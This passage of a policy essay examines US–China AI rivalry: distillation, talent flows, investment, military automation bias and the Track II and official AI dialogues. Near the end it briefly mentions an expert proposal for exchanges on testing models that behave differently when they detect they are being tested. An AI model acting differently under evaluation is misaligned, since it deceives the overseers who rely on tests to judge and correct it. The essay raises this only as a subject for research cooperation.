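An advantage in efficiency is hard to keep, however, especially for labs that publish their models. Suppose a Chinese lab with 10,000 chips finds a method that triples what it gets from each one, giving it the equivalent of 30,000. If an American lab with 100,000 chips copies the method, it has the equivalent of 300,000, and the gap has grown from 90,000 to 270,000. Scarcity also isn't the only source of such methods. Edelman himself mentioned that MIT students had made impressive advances in efficient training. His argument is stronger for using models than for training them. A hospital or factory that needs only a competent model benefits from cheap answers even if someone else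 has a far better model.

### How much do Chinese labs owe to American models?

Some of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was that the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

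In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model further. They also warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's account makes Chinese progress look stolen and stoppable and the other makes it look earned.

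The sources agree that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and a distilled model still needs chips to train and run. Distillation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the progress at the frontier, though it could explain a good deal of the low cost. One source blamed the delay at Z.ai partly on better American defenses, which suggests that distillation matters. The coming year will be a weaker test of how much it matters because Washington tightened access to chips in the same month, so a slowdown in 2027 could come from either the defenses or the chip restrictions.

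Edelman's point about restricting math also applies to distillation, because a model's answers are text that any paying customer can save. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, but distillation is not illegal. American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

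Americans also borrow, and Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, pointed to prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models. The two cases differ because the Chinese companies published those models for others to use. But strictly separating the two industries would do both some harm, and Chan warned in June that a crude attempt to cut the flow of models, people and research could backfire on the United States.

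### The researchers who stayed

Asked in June which country was better placed to lead in innovation, Edelman put talent first. He described the staff of American labs as a "relative United Nations" and said that the United States could squander this advantage.

Sheehan and Zhuang tested part of this in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Their sample was 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The 87 included 41 company employees, 40 professors, and six doctoral students or postdocs.

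With only 100 people in the sample, the true rate of staying could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent, which is still high. But the rate gives every researcher equal weight. One of the ten who left, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in China in 2023. His departure was a serious loss for the United States even though 87 others stayed.

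The study also follows people who had already come to the United States, so it can't show whether later researchers will come, and the signs there are worse. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled researchers at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. Researchers of Chinese origin grew from 29 percent of the sample to nearly half, and more of them chose to stay in China. Sheehan and Zhuang mention visa delays and suspicion of Chinese scientists, but also that Chinese companies now offer work at the frontier. American policy can do something about the delays and suspicion, but very little about the jobs in China. Edelman is right about the researchers America already has, but these figures are a reason to worry about the next generation.

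Export controls can make this problem worse. Jason Waite, a trade lawyer, told The New York Times in 2019 that if the rules kept foreigners from working on certain technologies in America, "it might be easier for people to just do this stuff in Europe". Flynn gave a similar warning about software controls. Chip controls avoid most of this danger because a foreign researcher in California can use an Nvidia chip without exporting it.

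Edelman also credited an American "predilection towards openness", by which he seems to have meant the freedom to build and release models. America has that freedom, but in 2019 openness also meant that companies published their research. By that measure, the leading Chinese labs, which release their weights, can now fairly claim to be more open than the American ones.

### Private money and government review

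Edelman guessed that Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon together have more free cash flow than the Chinese government can actually direct to AI now. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, totalled about $280 billion in 2024, according to their annual reports (Nvidia's covers the year to January 2025). China's government spent about $4 trillion that year, so it could outspend the companies if AI were its only priority. The guess is plausible but impossible to confirm, because Beijing doesn't publish how much it can direct to AI.

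Free cash flow is also an odd measure here, because building data centers reduces it. Apple, which builds few, had the most of the four. Planned investment is a better measure. By the figures in Chan's testimony, the four big American spenders each planned to invest, on average, about nine times as much in 2026 as Alibaba planned to invest per year. Much of China's spending on chips happens outside Alibaba, but the gap is wide enough to support Edelman's view that private money is an American advantage.

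The last advantage on his list was that no American agency reviews models before release, "for the time being". China has required developers to register many public AI services with its internet regulator since 2023. Congress may now narrow this difference. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described three major proposals, none of them law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also let the government block dangerous models.

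Edelman did not say whether Congress should leave things as they are. The harm from a review before release would depend on how long it took and what the developer could do in the meantime. If the American lead is six months and a review takes three, customers lose half of the lead, but the lab can still use the new model in its own research during the review. A review would therefore harm diffusion, where Edelman already thinks the United States might be slower, more than American innovation, where he is confident.

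## Military risk and talks with Beijing

Edelman's biggest worry about AI and national security is speed. On the June Brookings podcast, he described how a military misunderstanding could grow into a shooting war because AI leaves governments less time to decide and talk. He considers this a more immediate danger than killer robots.

His example was a downed plane, or an AI-equipped anti-aircraft system that goes wrong. He gave it only a few sentences, so the details here are illustrative. Suppose a Chinese air-defense battery shoots down an American patrol plane over the South China Sea. Software classified the plane as an attacker, and the officer in charge had a few seconds to object. Beijing does not know whether the software or the officer made the mistake, and its engineers may need days to find out. Washington has to decide within hours whether more shots are coming. It moves ships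 and aircraft closer as a precaution, which looks to Chinese commanders like preparation for an attack.

A phone call might stop this, but Edelman fears nobody would be able to describe what had happened. He also thinks there is little trust that countries will wait to field the technology until it is reliable. A government that had shot the plane down on purpose could also blame the software, so Washington might not believe an honest explanation.

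Having time to negotiate has helped the two countries in a crisis before. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the 24 Americans from the plane for 11 days while diplomats negotiated a letter of regret, and nothing forced either government to act before the talks ended.

### Petrov and automation bias

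Edelman thinks that having a person approve every important decision is not enough of a safeguard, because of automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. An officer who assumes the system is smarter than he is will approve whatever it recommends. Edelman therefore asks for "clear human minds" as well as human hands and eyes.

Edelman cited Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty at an early-warning center near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

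Edelman said that if Petrov had deferred to the machine, probably "none of us" would be here today. That may be too strong, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and ground radar would have shown no missiles a few minutes later. But his superiors would have had to consider a nuclear response in those minutes, at one of the tensest times of the Cold War.

Petrov was also right about the odds. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once a century. In a hundred years there will be about 101 alarms, 100 of them false. Any given alarm is almost certainly false, even though the system is right on 364 days out of 365. An officer who considers only the system's usual reliability will trust the alarm when he shouldn't, and he will be more tempted to do so if the system is more reliable.

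During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later noted that the Army had trained the crews to trust the system's software. Because the victims were on the same side as the crews, nobody had to wonder whether the shots were deliberate.

### Decisions at network speed

Edelman draws some reassurance from his years in cybersecurity. He recalled predictions from about 15 years ago that cyber conflict would force governments to make every decision at "network speed". That mostly did not happen for the biggest decisions. The United States reserves the right to respond when and how it chooses, and often responds outside the cyber domain. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, for example, the Obama administration took more than a month to announce sanctions.

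He does not think the comparison settles the matter, and said AI tests human control at least as much as cyber did. Air defense shows why, because a missile arrives in minutes, whereas a government can wait a month to answer a hack without making the theft worse. Michael O'Hanlon, in the same Brookings collection as Edelman's essay, expects that human battle managers will be unable to coordinate a defense against hundreds or thousands of incoming missiles and drones, and calls AI indispensable for the task. If he is right, armies will automate the kind of system in Edelman's example.

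A defensive battery may have to fire within seconds, but governments could still take longer to decide whether to bomb the base that launched the attack. Experience with cyber conflict suggests that leaders can refuse to be hurried even when the technology is fast.

Speed can also favor the defender, as Edelman thinks it may in cybersecurity.

### Seven years of unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I, and talks between experts and former officials Track II. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019, and it has continued under three American administrations. Edelman appeared with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, at the UN conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Hass, who also takes part, said on the July Brookings podcast that progress had been "very jagged", with sudden advances after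 some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

In 2024 the dialogue produced a glossary of AI terms. The glossary matters because two governments can agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. China has told the United Nations that one feature of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is that nobody can stop it once it has started. An air-defense battery that picks its own targets but has an off switch would not meet that definition, though many American experts would call it autonomous.

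Edelman thinks Track II is useful partly because its participants have no authority, which is the usual complaint about it. They can try out ideas that their governments are free to deny. He compared this with a UN group of cybersecurity experts in which he had worked for years. Governments could adopt or ignore the group's conclusions. Officials, he said, don't have time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies of every element", so they rely on outsiders to do the groundwork. He claimed only that Track II might contribute better ideas, not that it had more access.

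The weakness in this defense is that someone in government still has to take up the ideas. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan stressed at a Brookings event in October that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top".

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Edelman's best evidence that the talks mattered is a statement from Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, which affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." In his Brookings essay, Edelman recalled that about five years earlier, serious defense officials in both capitals had been nearly certain that the other side was putting AI on or near the nuclear button, even though everyone knew that the AI of the day was unreliable. He called this belief a human hallucination about AI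 and thought it more dangerous than the hallucinations AI models produce.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Patricia Kim described it in the same collection as a pledge to exclude AI from nuclear command and control. Either country could still use AI to detect missiles, assess an attack or recommend a response. The statement would also allow a situation like Petrov's, in which an officer has a few minutes to decide how to respond to a warning from an AI system.

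Edelman drew a method from the episode. Technical and policy experts first hold unofficial talks to learn what a technology does and how each side uses it. They then work with their governments to find commitments officials could make. Those commitments become the basis for norms, or shared expectations about how countries behave. He thought the method might also work for quantum computing and synthetic biology.

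Edelman credited the unofficial talks that preceded the statement with keeping the subject alive across administrations, and said that quiet official diplomacy then sped things up. He also wrote that formal engagement was "non-existent" at the time. That fits some of the earlier years but not 2024, when the two governments held official AI talks in Geneva in May and Sullivan went to Beijing in August.

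The May talks achieved little. The American side, which Chhabra helped lead, raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side complained about American technology restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, which left each side with its own idea of the agenda. Edelman said only that it "didn't go great, as I understand."

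Washington needed little persuading, since the Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 nuclear strategy to keep a human involved in decisions on nuclear use. Beijing's agreement is harder to explain, because it had suspended official arms-control talks four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Edelman suspects that anxiety about AI overcame China's usual reluctance to discuss its nuclear posture, at least in a small way. Five years of expert talks could have made the subject familiar and shown that it was safe to discuss.

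It is also possible that Xi agreed because China never planned to let a machine launch its missiles, so the promise took away no option he wanted. The public evidence can't separate these explanations, and Edelman took part in the dialogue, so he is well informed but not neutral. The talks probably helped, but nobody has shown that the statement would have failed without them, and a single success is weak evidence for a general method.

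### Promises that nobody can check

Nobody can verify the statement. An inspector can count missiles, but would have to see a country's most secret software and procedures to know whether a machine could order a launch. Kim wrote that implementation and verification would matter far more than rhetoric. Edelman's essay does not solve this problem. He valued the statement for "dispelling the worst myths" and for stating something obvious when relations were so bad that it needed to be said.

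An earlier agreement between the two countries shows what can go wrong when a promise depends on intent. In September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of business secrets intended to give its companies a commercial advantage, but they did not promise to stop spying. Suppose Chinese hackers copy the design of an American jet engine. They have kept the promise if they want it for the air force, but broken it if they want it for a state-owned maker of airliners. Because the stolen files are the same in both cases and China could use them for both purposes, the victim can't prove what the thief intended and the accused government can't prove its innocence.

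The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it. Edelman did not mention the pledge in Geneva. He recalled Obama raising intellectual property theft with Xi at their 2013 summit in Sunnylands, California, and said relations on the issue stayed tense.

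The nuclear statement is more likely to last because there is less to gain by breaking it. Stealing trade secrets can make a company rich, while a government that lets a machine start a nuclear war gains almost nothing. However, a country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to automate retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that purpose. Even then, the statement may make such a system harder to propose within each government. A Chinese general who proposed one, for example, would now have to argue against Xi's public position.

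### Mutual interest without trust

Edelman does not expect talks to produce trust. He said in Geneva that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The two sides can both want to avoid an accidental war without liking or believing each other. He pointed out that American and Soviet officials negotiated for decades on the same basis.

Both governments also fear what terrorists and criminals could do with AI, particularly in biology and cybersecurity. Edelman had heard concern about AI-assisted bioterrorism from Chinese participants and others. He thought it "a pretty tall order" for Trump and Xi to discuss something so sensitive. Kim thinks this threat should push the two countries to act in parallel, because AI is much easier to obtain and harder to monitor than enriched uranium.

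The two sides share an interest here, but they would quickly disagree about what to do. An American negotiator would want to start with China's open-weight models, which anyone, including terrorists, can download. Bessent has already described some Chinese models as "dangerous" and said that attackers use them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese negotiator could reply that the most capable hacking models are American.

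If terrorists anywhere can use the technology, a global body might seem better suited to the problem than talks between two countries. At the Geneva conference, people told Edelman that the world needed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. He called it a powerful and clear idea but doubted that it would work:

- International organizations might find it even harder than national governments to keep up with the technology.
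- Private companies, with a lot of help from academia, invented modern AI, so no government has a monopoly on it.
- An intergovernmental body usually leaves out companies and civil society, and Edelman credits their involvement with keeping the internet open and innovative.

An IAEA for AI would also need something to inspect. AI's closest equivalent to a uranium enrichment plant is a large data center, which is expensive, hard to hide and full of chips that an inspector could count. Inspections could help monitor the training of frontier models, but they would not help with a model that people have already copied onto thousands of computers.

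Edelman expects international organizations to find a role, and he understands why poorer countries want them to have one, since those countries feel that they receive the rules of AI without helping to write them. He favors several "interlocking" levels of governance and thinks US–China talks will stay at the forefront because those two countries have the most to gain and lose. An international agency with real power looks unlikely for now. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global regulation when he met Xi in Shenzhen in November.

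### What became of the official dialogue

In Geneva, Hass said that by announcing an AI dialogue in May, Trump and Xi had set an expectation of some progress before their September meeting in Washington. He urged both governments to agree on an agenda first this time. They have since moved quickly, at least on paper:

- On 20 September economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said four days later that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.
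- During Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced both.
- In a speech reported on 11 November by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said that the two countries were setting up the channel so that each could warn the other promptly about serious incidents.
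- On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without one.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, but it suggests that the experts were right to work on a glossary.

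The Shenzhen understanding would be the biggest advance since 2024, because it would extend human control from nuclear weapons to other major uses of force. It would also support Edelman's view that one modest commitment can lead to a broader one. So far, the evidence for the understanding is Bessent's account. Xi has called publicly for AI to remain under human control, which makes the account plausible. However, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. It also covers only major uses of force, so the accident Edelman fears, in which a single battery fires at a single plane, could happen without either side breaking its word.

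The choice of negotiators is another problem for the military side. The first round was part of the trade talks, and Bessent runs the Treasury. Economic officials can discuss cyberattacks on banks, but they are unlikely to know how an air-defense system chooses its targets. Trade talks also put AI safety close to the dispute over chips, and Washington tightened its controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. But Beijing suspended nuclear talks over Taiwan in 2024, which is a reason to doubt that the two can stay separate.

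Most of the experts at the October event wanted to start small. Chan suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, beginning with cases that are already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred standards and guidelines.

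An incident channel comes closest to meeting the need in Edelman's example of a downed plane, but it is useful only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Regular exchanges about smaller failures might make officials on both sides more willing to answer calls. They would also give Washington some basis for judging whether a Chinese officer who blames the software is telling the truth.
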